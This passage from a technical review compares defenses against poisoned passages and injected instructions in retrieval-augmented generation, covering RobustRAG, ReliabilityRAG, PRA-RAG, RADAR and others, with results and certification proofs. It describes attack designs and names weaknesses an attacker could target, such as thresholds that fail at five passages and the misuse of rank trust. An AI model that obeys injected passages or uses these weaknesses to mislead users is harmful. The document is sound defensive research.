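RobustRAG reduced attack success rates from as high as 97% to 15% or less, and it worked about equally well against injected instructions and false statements. It doesn't need to detect an attack, because it limits each passage's influence whatever the passage contains. The attacks were not designed to beat RobustRAG, so these rates don't show the worst case. Xiang and colleagues address the worst case by calculating certified accuracy, the share of queries proved to be answered correctly whatever the poisoned passages contain.

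Both models are also old and small. In 2026, Zhurekbay and colleagues reran RobustRAG on newer models, including GPT-5.2, with k = 5 and one poisoned passage. The table gives the range of success rates across five attacks, first without a defense and then with RobustRAG.

| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 55–92% → 15–21% | 66–99% → 32–37% | 40–91% → 8–14% |
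| GPT-5-mini | 50–84% → 12–16% | 55–90% → 23–29% | 37–90% → 4–10% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 34–60% → 6–10% | 35–49% → 9–17% | 35–48% → 3–10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56–88% → 13–18% | 55–92% → 38–44% | 47–85% → 18–22% |

RobustRAG protects these models too, although one poisoned passage among five is a harder test than one among ten. It also makes the choice of attack hardly matter. Without a defense, the best and worst attacks on GPT-5.2 differed by 33 to 51 points, depending on the question set. With RobustRAG, they differed by at most six. Isolation should have this effect because most of these attacks differ in how they get the model to disregard other passages, and the model sees no other passages when it reads each one in a separate call.

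Another rerun, in *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026), was much less favorable. It tested an adapted version of keyword aggregation against PoisonedRAG, mainly with Llama 3 8B and again with one poisoned passage among five. On Natural Questions, the attacker's answer appeared in 42 of 100 responses with the defense and 64 without it. On HotpotQA, the defense removed the attacker's answer from 15 responses but introduced it into 15 others, leaving the total at 60.

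Some of those 60 responses may have mentioned the false answer without accepting it, so Dahal and Xiong also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response endorsed it. On Natural Questions the number of endorsements fell from 42 to 20. HotpotQA still showed no clear improvement, with endorsements in 35% of undefended responses and 38% of defended ones. The 38% figure comes from a subset of 79 questions.

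The two reruns differ in ways that could explain part of the gap. Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack, which excludes many that the model would get wrong anyway. Dahal and Xiong's figures imply that the attacker's answer appeared in at least 13 of 100 HotpotQA responses with no poison and no defense. The keyword threshold may also have contributed, because with k = 5 and the default α it can't exceed 1 and would have filtered out nothing. The published defaults are therefore unreliable for an operator who retrieves only five passages.

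### Questions that need two passages

RobustRAG did worst on HotpotQA in both reruns, probably because HotpotQA questions require combining facts. For example, to answer "Who first climbed the highest mountain?", a model might need both a passage that identifies Everest as the highest mountain and another that reports that Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay were the first to climb Everest. If the model reads each passage separately and relies strictly on its text, it replies "I don't know" both times.

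A single poisoned passage can supply both steps, stating that Mount Fuji is the highest mountain and that a monk climbed it first. If every legitimate passage leads to "I don't know", only the attacker's answer remains. Then n = 1, the threshold falls to 0.2, and the final call receives only the attacker's keywords.

Larger groups help only if the two facts are in the same group. If the ten passages are in random order, groups of three put a given pair together 20% of the time. A system could instead try every possible pair of passages, but only one of the 45 pairs would contain both facts, while a poisoned passage that answers the question by itself would appear in nine.

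A later defense, *PRA-RAG* (2026), does use combinations of passages. It represents each combination as a vector and selects the center of the smallest ball that covers a majority of these vectors. With eight passages retrieved and 20% of them poisoned, it kept attack success on MS-MARCO to 1% with Vicuna-7B, an old model, and answered 68% of the questions correctly. Most MS-MARCO queries don't require combining facts, so this result is little evidence of how well PRA-RAG handles questions like the one above.

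Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking such a question into simpler ones and applying RobustRAG to each, but leave this for future work. The system would first ask for the highest mountain, then ask who first climbed Everest, with separate passages and a separate vote for each question. A wrong first answer would make the second question wrong too. If each step were right 80% of the time independently, both would be right only 64% of the time.

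Reading passages separately can also stop attacks that depend on combining them. InceptionRAG splits its claims across passages, and Dahal and Xiong built an attack in which a planted passage misleads the model only when it is read with a genuine one. Both attacks should fail because the model never reads the passages together, which is also why it can't connect Everest with Hillary and Tenzing.

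### Why a panel of models is not a substitute

An operator could give all the passages together to several models, so that each model can still combine facts from different passages. The third stage of TriShieldRAG does this with Claude, Mistral Small and a small Llama 3.2 model. The three come from different companies and were trained on different data, so they might make different mistakes.

Mohanty and colleagues tested this on 100 Natural Questions queries, controlling how many of five passages were poisoned. The earlier stage that scores passages for trust was also running.

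| Poisoned passages among five | Attack success | Average agreement between models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed most when all five passages were poisoned, and their answers were then almost always wrong. Agreement showed that the passages were consistent with each other, which they can be whether they are accurate or false. A system that treats agreement as confidence would therefore be most confident when every passage was poisoned.

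The panel's votes are not independent because all three models read the same text, so one poisoned passage reaches every model, however many are added. If ten passages each go to a separate call, the poisoned one reaches only one call, even if the same model handles all ten. Mohanty and colleagues also conclude from their own design that independence comes from isolation, not from using models from different vendors. In their test on Natural Questions, an adaptive attacker who planted five passages per question succeeded 62% of the time against the complete system, compared with 56% against a single undefended model.

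A panel can also outvote a member that answers correctly. On several questions, Claude gave the correct answer or pointed out that the passages contradicted each other, but the two smaller models repeated the poisoned answer and outvoted Claude. When the panel disagreed, the system discarded the passage with the lowest trust score and asked again. With no poison present, the system discarded a legitimate passage on 11 of 100 questions because it treated different phrasings of the same fact as disagreement.

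Using different models guards against errors peculiar to one of them. Isolation alone doesn't, because a model that misunderstands a question may misunderstand it in all ten calls. An operator could combine the two methods by sending separate passages to different models, as long as no model sees more than its share. But this would not make the sources independent, so an attacker who plants three Fuji passages would still get three votes, whichever models read them.

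Letting the models discuss their answers weakens the separation between passages. In MADAM-RAG, a separate agent reads each document and the agents then debate, so a poisoned answer can influence the others. The debate can also end without an answer. In *Architecture Matters* (2026), a comparison of four RAG designs, MADAM-RAG failed to answer 41.4% of questions when there was no attack.

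## Proving a bound on what a few poisoned passages can do

RobustRAG did well in most of these tests, but an attacker who has studied it could write a passage aimed at its weakest point. Researchers have often broken published defenses this way, so Xiang and colleagues also calculate the most damage that a few poisoned passages could do. The result is a certificate, a proof that this limit holds for one query, one model and one set of honest passages, whatever the attacker writes.

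### What the certificate guarantees

The proof starts from a budget k', the largest number of poisoned passages that the attacker can place among the k retrieved. Let R be the set of all answers the system could give, across every possible text for those passages and every position they could take in the ranking. If M(r, g) scores an answer r against the correct answer g, the certified score for the query is

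τ = min M(r, g), over every answer r in R

For short questions, M is 1 if the response contains the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The certified score τ is therefore 1 only if every response the attacker could cause contains the correct answer. Certified accuracy is the average of τ over a set of test queries. Xiang and colleagues give ordinary RAG a certified accuracy of zero, because it joins the passages into one prompt, where a single passage could control the whole response.

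Isolation makes it possible to prove a bound without testing every possible poisoned passage. The poisoned passages push the k' lowest-ranked honest ones off the list and leave the other k − k' in place. The model reads each of these in its own call, so its answers to them stay the same whatever the attacker writes. This requires a model that always gives the same output for the same input, so Xiang and colleagues had it pick the most probable token at every step. The proof then only has to consider how k' extra answers could change the combined result. The positions of the poisoned passages in the ranking don't matter either, because neither of RobustRAG's rules for combining answers depends on their order.

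Filters rarely come with a guarantee like this. Sharma presents a theorem that no fixed filter can provide one if it judges a passage only by its text and the query, because an attacker can always find fluent, relevant text that passes and add a false claim to it. The theorem is too broad as stated, since a filter that rejected every passage would let no poison through. The printed proof also covers only filters that apply a threshold. The theorem does describe the problem with the filters covered earlier, which don't limit the damage from a passage they let through.

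### Counting votes

Majority voting on a multiple-choice question gives the simplest certificate. Let A be the number of votes for the leading answer among the k − k' untouched passages, and B the number for the runner-up. The attacker's best strategy is to give all k' votes to the runner-up, so the leading answer is safe if

A − B > k'

Suppose the mountain query is multiple choice and k' = 1. Of the nine untouched passages, six vote for Everest, one votes for Mauna Kea, and the two about mountaineering don't vote. Everest leads by five, so one more vote can't change the result. With k' = 3, the attacker displaces two more honest passages. If both voted for Everest, it leads Mauna Kea by only four votes to one. Three poisoned votes for Mauna Kea would then produce a tie, so the certificate fails. The attacker does better by supporting Mauna Kea than Fuji, because an honest passage already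 votes for Mauna Kea.

An attacker who can edit existing pages, as on a company wiki, is harder to guard against. Each edit can turn a vote for the leading answer into a vote for the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two, so the lead among all k original passages must exceed 2k'.

### Which keywords the attacker controls

Keyword aggregation keeps a keyword if its count reaches the threshold μ = min(α × n, β), where n is the number of answers. A poisoned passage that produces an answer can add one to the count of any keyword, but it also adds one to n, which can raise the threshold.

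Suppose the untouched passages produce h answers, and c of these contain a particular keyword. If all the poisoned passages answer too, n = h + k', and the keyword falls into one of three groups:

- If c ≥ μ, the system always keeps it.
- If c + k' < μ, the system never keeps it.
- If c is below μ but c + k' is not, the attacker decides.

Poisoned passages can also make the model reply "I don't know", which lowers n, so a full check repeats this sorting for each possible value of n.

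The certification program then builds every keyword list the attacker could cause. Each contains all the keywords that are always kept and a subset of those the attacker controls. The program runs RobustRAG's final call on every list and takes the worst score. If the attacker controls m keywords, there are 2^m lists, which is manageable because m is usually less than ten.

In the mountain example with k' = 1, the nine untouched passages produce seven answers. A poisoned answer makes eight, and with the default α of 0.2 and β of 3, the system always keeps the Everest keywords and drops "Fuji". But the attacker can raise the counts of "Mauna", "Kea" and "Mauna Kea" from one to two, above the threshold of 1.6. Each of these three keywords can be kept or dropped, so there are eight possible keyword lists. If the model answers Everest from all eight, no single poisoned passage can change that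 answer. The query has no certificate if the model answers Mauna Kea from even one of them.

The procedure depends on keeping the attacker from adding new words. Since k' poisoned passages can raise a new word's count from zero to k', they fail to get it onto the list only if

k' < min(α × (h + k'), β)

The table applies this to one poisoned passage with the default settings.

| Honest answers | Threshold when the poisoned passage answers | Can the attacker add a new word? |
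|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.0 | No |
| 7 | 1.6 | No |
| 5 | 1.2 | No |
| 4 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.6 | Yes |

With four honest answers, the attacker can add "Fuji" or any other word. The number of possible lists is then unlimited, so the program can't check them all and should give the query a score of zero.

Xiang and colleagues' printed procedure lacks this step. It sorts only the keywords that appear in honest answers, so it overlooks words that only the attacker uses. Their formula for the attacker-controlled group covers counts from μ − k' up to μ, which at a threshold of 1 would include every word with a count of zero. Their software may handle this correctly, but if it follows the printed procedure, some of the certified accuracies for keyword aggregation are too high, possibly by a lot, because many searches return few helpful passages.

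The paper also gives inconsistent values for α. It is 0.2 in the description of the main experiments but 0.3 in another comparison, which reports the same certified results for Mistral. At 0.3, three honest answers would be enough to keep out a new word.

An operator should check the inequality before relying on the defaults. Setting α to 0.2 gives no guarantee against even one poisoned passage when k = 5, or against two when k = 10. Raising α to 0.5 reduces the first part of the condition to h > k', so honest answers must outnumber poisoned ones. The operator must also set β above k'.

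### Certifying one token at a time

For decoding aggregation, let A and B be the two highest token totals from the untouched passages. Since no probability exceeds 1, k' poisoned passages can widen or narrow the gap A − B by at most k'. The system writes the leading token only if the gap exceeds η, and otherwise uses the model's own prediction without any passages, which leaves four cases:

| Gap between the top two tokens | What the system could write next |
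|---|---|
| More than η + k' | Only the leading token |
| At most η + k', but more than \|η − k'\| | The leading token or the model's own prediction |
| At most η − k', but more than 0 | Only the model's own prediction |
| Anything else | Possibly any token, so certification fails |

Suppose the answer so far is "Mount", and each Everest passage gives "Everest" a probability of 0.9. The Mauna Kea passage gives "Everest" 0.3 and the runner-up, "Fuji", 0.1. With one poisoned passage, the possible next tokens depend on the number of Everest passages and on η.

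| Everest passages | Gap | η = 0 | η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.6 | "Everest" | "Everest" |
| 4 | 3.8 | "Everest" | "Everest" or the model's own prediction |
| 3 | 2.9 | "Everest" | The model's own prediction |
| 0 | 0.2 | No guarantee | The model's own prediction |

At η = 0, the setting for short answers, the two middle cases can't occur, so the query scores zero unless the gap exceeds k' at every token. If η is at least k', certification fails only on an exact tie. The answer can still be inaccurate, because a model with no knowledge of a private document could guess wrong.

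When the attacker can choose between two tokens, the program has to follow both, since each leads to a different continuation. The possible answers form a tree, and ten such choices along each path would give 1,024 answers. For biographies, the number of answers sometimes exceeded 1,000. Grading them all with a language model would have been too expensive, so in some experiments Xiang and colleagues graded a random 100 and took the lowest score.

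A score estimated this way is not a strict lower bound, because the worst answer in a sample can be better than the worst answer overall. If one biography in 1,000 were much worse than the rest, a sample of 100 would miss it 90% of the time.

### Certified results

The table shows results for k = 10 and k' = 1, with each passage read separately. Each cell gives accuracy with no attack, followed by certified accuracy.

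| Model and method | Multiple choice | RealtimeQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, voting | 81% → 71% | – | – |
| Mistral-7B, keyword | – | 71% → 38% | 61% → 26% |
| Mistral-7B, decoding | – | 62% → 37% | 62% → 29% |
| Llama-2-7B, voting | 78% → 69% | – | – |
| Llama-2-7B, keyword | – | 64% → 34% | 56% → 31% |
| Llama-2-7B, decoding | – | 61% → 31% | 53% → 36% |

Certified accuracy was 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions, 31% to 38% on RealtimeQA and 26% to 36% on Natural Questions. Accuracy was highest on multiple choice partly because the answers are easy to count and the attacker can't invent a new option.

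Each set had 100 queries. For a result of 38%, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 29% to 48%, so the differences between the two methods on RealtimeQA could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 with keyword aggregation had similar scores of 37.8% on RealtimeQA and 37% on Natural Questions. The GPT-3.5 scores don't prove a bound because they are averages over five runs of a model that could give different answers to the same prompt.

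The attacks Xiang and colleagues ran did much less damage than the certificates allow for. With keyword aggregation on RealtimeQA, Mistral answered 72% of questions correctly under both attacks, compared with a certified 38%. The true worst case lies between these figures. A cleverer attack might do more damage than the ones they tried, but the proof may also cover keyword lists that no real passage could produce.

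Poisoned passages cannot affect a model that answers without retrieval, so its accuracy is a useful baseline for RobustRAG's guarantee. Without retrieval, Mistral answered 30% of Natural Questions correctly, slightly more than the 26% and 29% that RobustRAG could certify. For that model and question set, the reason to use RobustRAG is its accuracy of about 60% when there is no attack, not its guarantee. The guarantee is more useful on RealtimeQA, where Mistral without retrieval answered only 8% correctly. Llama without retrieval answered 10% of Natural Questions correctly, well below the 31% and 36% that RobustRAG certified for it.

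GPT-3.5 graded the generated biographies from 0 to 100 against reference texts that GPT-4 had written from Wikipedia. The certified scores therefore limit how far GPT-3.5's grade could fall, but they don't directly limit factual errors.

| Method | Mistral-7B, no attack | Mistral-7B, certified | Llama-2-7B, no attack | Llama-2-7B, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 64.8 | 46.6 | 62.2 | 46.4 |
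| Decoding, η = 1 | 71.2 | 45.6 (sampled) | 70.6 | 38.8 (sampled) |
| Decoding, η = 4 | 63.4 | 51.2 | 62.4 | 41.6 |

Mistral without retrieval scored 59.4, higher than any of its certified scores, while Llama without retrieval scored only 19.6.

### More than one poisoned passage

Certified accuracy falls as the budget rises. An earlier version of the paper gives results for Mistral with up to three poisoned passages among ten, using stricter keyword settings of α = 0.5 and β = 5.

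| Poisoned passages | Multiple choice | RealtimeQA, keyword | RealtimeQA, decoding | Natural Questions, keyword | Natural Questions, decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 44% | 41% | 46% | 34% |
| 2 | 60% | 38% | 27% | 40% | 18% |
| 3 | 53% | 34% | 20% | 27% | 4% |

When half of the passages are poisoned, certified accuracy for voting falls to zero, because five untouched passages can't produce a lead of more than five. Decoding with η = 0 has the same limit. With a high η, certified accuracy can stay above zero, but only because the system falls back on what the model already knows.

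Stricter keyword settings protect more queries but discard more legitimate keywords. Xiang and colleagues found that accuracy without an attack could fall from 59% to 52%. Retrieving more passages also helped, but the improvement was smaller beyond about ten because lower-ranked passages added less new information.

Reading passages in groups weakens the guarantee. With ten passages in groups of three, one poisoned passage leaves only three of the four groups untouched. The poisoned passage's position now also matters, because inserting it shifts the passages below it and can change which honest passages the model reads together, so the certification program has to try all ten positions and keep the lowest score.

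Certified accuracy is lower still when an attacker edits one passage instead of inserting one. In the newer version of the paper, Mistral's fell from 71% to 59% on multiple choice and, with decoding aggregation, from 37% to 23% on RealtimeQA and from 29% to 13% on Natural Questions. These figures are the relevant ones for an operator worried mainly about changes to existing pages.

### How to read a certificate

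Calculating certified accuracy requires the correct answers and the passages as they were before any attack. Researchers have these for a test set, but an operator doesn't have either for a live query. A result of 38% estimates how often the guarantee would hold on similar questions with similar search results, but the operator can't use it to tell which live answers are safe.

An operator who uses majority voting could run a more limited check on live queries. If the leading answer is ahead by more than 2k' votes, replacing any k' passages would not change the winner. The result is therefore the same as it would have been without the attack, although it may still be wrong.

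The guarantee depends on the quality of the honest passages. If six honest pages give the same wrong height for a mountain, RobustRAG will repeat the mistake even without an attack. When the model reads each passage separately, the method usually can't certify answers to questions that require facts from two passages. RobustRAG's certificates account for the model's mistakes on the test queries because the program runs the model on each case. The guarantee that Shen and colleagues prove for ReliabilityRAG instead depends on an assumption about how often the model errs.

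A certificate also assumes a value for k'. If it assumes that the attacker controls at most one passage in the top ten, it provides no evidence for that limit and no protection if the attacker controls two. PoisonedRAG filled nearly all of the top five with its own passages, far more than these methods can certify against. The operator has to justify the value of k' from controls on who can add documents and from tests of the retriever.

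A certified answer can still include a wrong one, because the scoring counts a response as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it. "Mount Everest or Mauna Kea" would pass. The proof also covers only the final answer. If the separate calls can use tools, an injected instruction could make the model send an email or fetch a web page before the system combines the answers, so the operator should turn tools off for those calls.

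In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues raise similar concerns about certified robustness in AI in general. They argue that practitioners lack clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes, and that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can themselves create security risks.

### Bounds on embeddings and on probabilities

A correct proof can still limit something that matters little to the user. *PRA-RAG* represents passage combinations as vectors and picks the center of the smallest ball containing most of them. It limits how far poisoned passages can move that center. Suppose that, whichever k' passages the attacker replaces, a ball of radius R around the original center still contains a majority of the vectors. The smallest ball after the attack then has a radius of at most R and also contains a majority. Two majorities must share at least one vector, so the two centers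 are at most 2R apart. The program only approximates the center, which raises the limit to three times the estimated radius.

This works only if most combinations contain no poisoned passages. Eight passages form 28 pairs, of which 15, just over half, are clean when two passages are poisoned, and only ten are clean when three are.

The distance is an angle between vectors, and a small angle doesn't mean the answer is right. In the RAGShield tests, for example, altering a tax deduction moved the passage's embedding by only about one degree, which a limit on movement in the embedding space could easily allow. Such a limit could also be too loose to exclude anything, because two vectors can't be more than 180 degrees apart, and three times an estimated radius of 60 degrees is already 180 degrees.

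For agent memory, Sharma limits the probability of a false answer. If p is the chance that one of SMSR's random draws contains no poisoned memory, the chance that at least three of the five draws contain one is

δ = Σ C(5, i) × (1 − p)^i × p^(5 − i), for i = 3, 4 and 5

The bound counts every draw that includes poison as a success for the attacker, so it holds even if the model never resists a false memory. But it assumes that the judge never labels an answer from a clean draw as malicious.

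| Poisoned memories among the 20 | Highest chance of a false answer | Retrieved memories needed to reduce it to about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 21 |
| 2 | 40.2% | 39 |
| 3 | 68.4% | 57 |

The bound suits memory better than a certificate for a fixed collection in that an operator can see how the risk grows as an attacker adds entries. But a small store gives weak protection. With 11 memories, one of them poisoned, the bound on the attack's success rate is 41.5%, and the attack succeeded in 37.8% of 450 trials. A paraphrased version of the attack succeeded in 43.1%, slightly above the bound but within sampling error.

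The 10.4% applies to each query separately because the system draws new samples every time. If ten users asked about the poisoned subject, the worst-case chance that at least one got the false answer would be about 67%.

Sharma's proof also doesn't match the printed algorithm. The proof assumes that the attacker needs at least three of the five verdicts, but the algorithm returns the most common of three labels: correct, malicious and neither. Two malicious verdicts, two correct ones and one "neither" would produce a tie. If ties went to the attacker, the bound for one poisoned memory would rise from 10.4% to 36.7%. Sharma suggests using seven draws to lower the bound to 7.1%. But three malicious verdicts could then win outright against two correct and two "neither", and the bound would be 24.4%. An operator can restore the stated bound by having the system decline to answer unless more than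 half of the verdicts agree.

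## Finding the largest group of passages that agree

RobustRAG's keyword method discards most of what the passages contain, so it is poorly suited to long answers. ReliabilityRAG, the defense by Shen and colleagues, also has the model answer from each passage separately, but it uses those answers only to decide which passages to trust. The model then reads the full text of the chosen passages in one prompt.

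### Testing the answers for contradictions

The method has five steps:

1. The model answers the question from each passage alone. The system drops any passage that leads to "I don't know".
2. A natural language inference (NLI) model compares every pair of answers. Such a model judges whether one statement supports another, contradicts it or does neither. If it gives contradiction a probability of at least 0.5, the pair counts as contradictory.
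3. The system draws a graph with a point for each passage and a line between each contradictory pair.
4. It finds the largest set of points with no lines between them, known as the maximum independent set. If several sets are equally large, search rank decides.
5. The model answers the question from the full text of the passages in that set.

Suppose a search returns five passages for the mountain query. Passages 1, 2 and 3 give Everest as the answer, while 4 and 5 are poisoned and give Fuji. Every Fuji passage contradicts every Everest passage, so the largest set without a contradiction is {1, 2, 3}, and the model reads only those three.

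Now suppose the NLI model fails to detect that passage 5 contradicts passages 1 and 2. The set {1, 2, 5} then also has three members and no detected contradictions. ReliabilityRAG breaks the tie by listing each set in rank order and picking the one with the higher-ranked passage at the first place where they differ. Both sets begin with 1 and 2, and 3 ranks above 5, so the system still picks {1, 2, 3}. If the poisoned passage had ranked third and the honest one fifth, the same rule would have picked the set containing the poisoned passage.

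When two tied sets have no passages in common, the set with the highest-ranked passage wins. For example, if two Everest pages tie with two Fuji pages, Fuji wins when one of its pages is the first search result.

The passages in the largest set don't contradict each other, but they don't necessarily agree. An answer like "it depends how you measure" may contradict nothing and could join any set. Once a poisoned passage is in the set, the model reads its whole text along with the others, so an injected instruction can work again. An attacker could write a passage that leads the model to answer "Everest" when it reads the passage alone, but tells it to answer "Fuji" if other passages are present. Shen and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

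Like RobustRAG, the method helps little with questions that need facts from two passages, because the system may drop both of them before it builds the graph.

### Search rank as a reliability signal

Shen and colleagues break ties by rank because search engine companies have fought manipulation of their results for more than twenty years, so an attacker should find it easier to place a page fortieth than first. An exhaustive search is practical only up to about 20 passages, because the number of sets to check doubles with each added passage. For longer lists, a second version of ReliabilityRAG relies much more heavily on rank.

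With 50 passages, the system gives the passage at rank i a weight proportional to 0.9^(i − 1). In each of 20 rounds, it draws two passages at random using these weights, and the model answers from that pair. The system then looks for contradictions among the 20 answers, as it did with single passages. The table shows how often these settings would draw a passage at least once if every passage were relevant. It also shows how often a poisoned passage ended up in the final set in a test with Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA.

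| Rank of the poisoned passage | Weight | Drawn at least once | In the final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% | 99% | 61.4% |
| 25 | 0.8% | 28% | 12.3% |
| 50 | 0.06% | 2% | 0.8% |

The system resists low-ranked poison mostly because it rarely reads low-ranked pages, whether poisoned or not. When the poisoned passage is at rank 1, the system nearly always reads it, and the contradiction test failed to filter it out more than half the time.

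The experiments also don't test the argument about search engines. Google's snippets were often cut off, so Shen and colleagues reordered them with a reranking model, then placed the poisoned passage at the rank they wanted to study. An attacker can write a passage to suit a reranker, which doesn't take a site's reputation into account. In a company's own index, where vector similarity alone sets the order, PoisonedRAG's passages usually come first, so trusting high ranks would help the attacker. An operator there could instead base the weights on source trust scores, which the sampling version accepts.

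### What the theorem requires

ReliabilityRAG's main theorem concerns the version that checks single passages. It states that the largest set contains no poisoned passage with probability at least 1 − e^(−O(k)), which approaches 1 as the number of passages k grows. Let m = k − k' be the number of honest passages, μ a constant between 0 and 1/2, and δ one between 0 and 1. The theorem has these conditions:

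- The attacker controls at most a fifth of the passages.
- The NLI model wrongly finds a contradiction between two honest answers with a probability below μ/m.
- It misses a contradiction between an honest and a poisoned answer with a probability below ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em), where e is about 2.718.
- Its errors on different pairs are independent, which the proof assumes.
- k is "large enough".

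With ten passages, two of them poisoned, and μ at 1/4, the NLI model must find false contradictions between honest answers at most 3.1% of the time and miss real ones at most 23% of the time. The model that Shen and colleagues use is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% accurate on a deliberately hard one. A 9% error rate would exceed the first limit and a 30% rate would exceed both, although short factual answers may be easier to compare than the sentences in those tests. The first limit also becomes stricter as k grows, falling to 0.6% with 50 passages, ten of them poisoned.

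The last condition is the most restrictive in practice. The method can fail if false contradictions break up the honest group, and the proof gives an upper bound of exp(−μ(m − 1)/6) on the probability of this. For 20 passages with four poisoned, and μ still at 1/4, the bound is 54%. It falls below 5% only at about 90 passages, which is far too many for an exhaustive search.

For realistic numbers of passages, simulations are better evidence. Shen and colleagues generated 5,000 random graphs for each setting, with 5% of honest pairs wrongly marked as contradictory and 20% or 40% of real contradictions missed. Poisoned passages almost never entered the largest set until they made up about three of ten passages, or seven of 20. These simulations also treat the errors as independent, but if an attacker finds wording that causes an NLI error in one comparison, the same wording will probably cause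 errors in every comparison.

A second theorem gives a much stronger result if the contradiction tests are perfect. For any k, the largest set is exactly the set of honest passages as long as fewer than half of them all are poisoned. "Perfect" also means that no two honest answers contradict each other, so an honest page that favors Mauna Kea would violate the condition.

All these fractions count only passages that help answer the question. By the figures given earlier, roughly three of ten search results contain the answer, so a single poisoned passage may be one of only four counted, which is already more than a fifth.

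For the sampling version, Shen and colleagues consider a case where poisoned passages hold 10% of the weight, about as much as the top result. A sample of two passages is then clean 81% of the time, and the probability that at least half of the 20 samples are clean is at least 97.86%. But having half of them clean is enough only if the contradiction tests are perfect. For imperfect tests, the theorem requires that at most a fifth of the samples contain poison, which has a probability of only about 67%.

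### Results beside RobustRAG

Shen and colleagues compared ReliabilityRAG with RobustRAG's keyword method on ten passages, one of them poisoned. GPT-4o graded the answers. Each cell gives accuracy with the poisoned passage ranked first, then with it ranked last. For biographies, the cells give a score out of 100 instead of accuracy.

| Model and attack | RealtimeQA: RobustRAG | RealtimeQA: ReliabilityRAG | Natural Questions: RobustRAG | Natural Questions: ReliabilityRAG | Biographies: RobustRAG | Biographies: ReliabilityRAG |
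|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, instruction | 53 / 55 | 68 / 60 | 44 / 44 | 55 / 58 | 57 / 57 | 70 / 72 |
| Mistral-7B, false statement | 53 / 55 | 70 / 70 | 44 / 44 | 57 / 58 | 56 / 57 | 67 / 66 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction | 61 / 60 | 66 / 68 | 50 / 52 | 57 / 59 | 53 / 52 | 71 / 72 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, false statement | 61 / 60 | 67 / 68 | 51 / 53 | 57 / 60 | 53 / 51 | 69 / 71 |
| GPT-4o-mini, instruction | 68 / 70 | 70 / 76 | 58 / 59 | 60 / 65 | 60 / 61 | 78 / 79 |
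| GPT-4o-mini, false statement | 67 / 68 | 70 / 76 | 58 / 59 | 64 / 66 | 61 / 65 | 79 / 80 |

ReliabilityRAG did better in every cell. Its advantage on biographies was 9 to 20 points, as expected for a method that keeps the full text. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the two methods did about equally well with Llama and GPT-4o-mini when a false statement was ranked first.

With 50 passages and an injected instruction at rank 1, 25 or 50, the results depend more on rank.

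| Model | RealtimeQA: RobustRAG | RealtimeQA: ReliabilityRAG | Natural Questions: RobustRAG | Natural Questions: ReliabilityRAG | Biographies: RobustRAG | Biographies: ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 48 / 51 / 51 | 54 / 68 / 72 | 46 / 47 / 47 | 52 / 59 / 60 | 59 / 60 / 60 | 58 / 70 / 64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54 / 52 / 55 | 65 / 68 / 71 | 53 / 53 / 54 | 50 / 55 / 56 | 57 / 58 / 57 | 64 / 67 / 70 |
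| GPT-4o-mini | 63 / 61 / 63 | 69 / 79 / 77 | 61 / 63 / 63 | 61 / 67 / 69 | 67 / 67 / 66 | 76 / 77 / 78 |

ReliabilityRAG has a disadvantage that accuracy doesn't show, which is that attacks can succeed much more often when the poisoned passage ranks first. With Mistral on RealtimeQA, the attack success rate was about 22% when the poisoned passage ranked first and 1% when it ranked last. RobustRAG's rate hardly changed with rank and was lower than ReliabilityRAG's at rank 1. An operator who cares more about keeping out the attacker's answer than about getting the right one might still prefer RobustRAG.

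ReliabilityRAG is more accurate than keyword aggregation when several passages at the bottom of the list are poisoned. In one test, all ten passages contained the answer before the last four were poisoned. Mistral's accuracy was about 52% with ReliabilityRAG and 26% with keyword aggregation.

Shen and colleagues also tried an attack aimed at the contradiction test. NLI models rarely treat "Everest or Fuji" as contradicting "Everest", so the injected instruction told the model to give both answers. With 50 passages and the poisoned one ranked first, it entered the final set for 72.4% of queries, up from 61.4%. Accuracy still rose slightly, from 55.2% to 57.8%, because the model often chose the correct half of the answer. The attack was also weaker without any defense, so this test mostly shows that using a vague answer to get past the filter makes the attack less effective. A passage that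 gives a vague answer when read alone but a definite one when read with others would be a harder test.

Another experiment suggests that finding contradictions is only part of what protects the answer. Shen and colleagues reversed each NLI result with a probability of 50%, which makes the graph random. With ten passages and one injected instruction, Mistral still answered 51% to 55% of RealtimeQA questions correctly, about as many as with RobustRAG. In a random graph of ten passages, the largest group with no contradictions marked between them usually has about four, so a lone poisoned passage is more likely to be left out than kept. With only 10% of the results reversed, accuracy was 65% to 67%.

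### Weighing agreement as well as contradiction

ReliabilityRAG turns each comparison into a yes or no and treats all contradictions alike. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, keep the NLI model's scores as numbers between 0 and 1. RADAR looks for the division into kept and removed passages that has the lowest total cost:

cost = Σ F(i) over kept passages + Σ S(i) over removed passages + Σ M(i, j) over separated pairs

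M(i, j) measures how strongly the answers from passages i and j support each other, so separating two passages that agree carries a large penalty. S(i) is the score for keeping passage i. It is the passage's centrality times exp(−i/k), where i is the passage's rank. Centrality is high when the passage's answer agrees with other well-supported answers. F(i) is the score for removing the passage. It is the average strength with which other answers contradict the passage's answer, with central answers given more weight.

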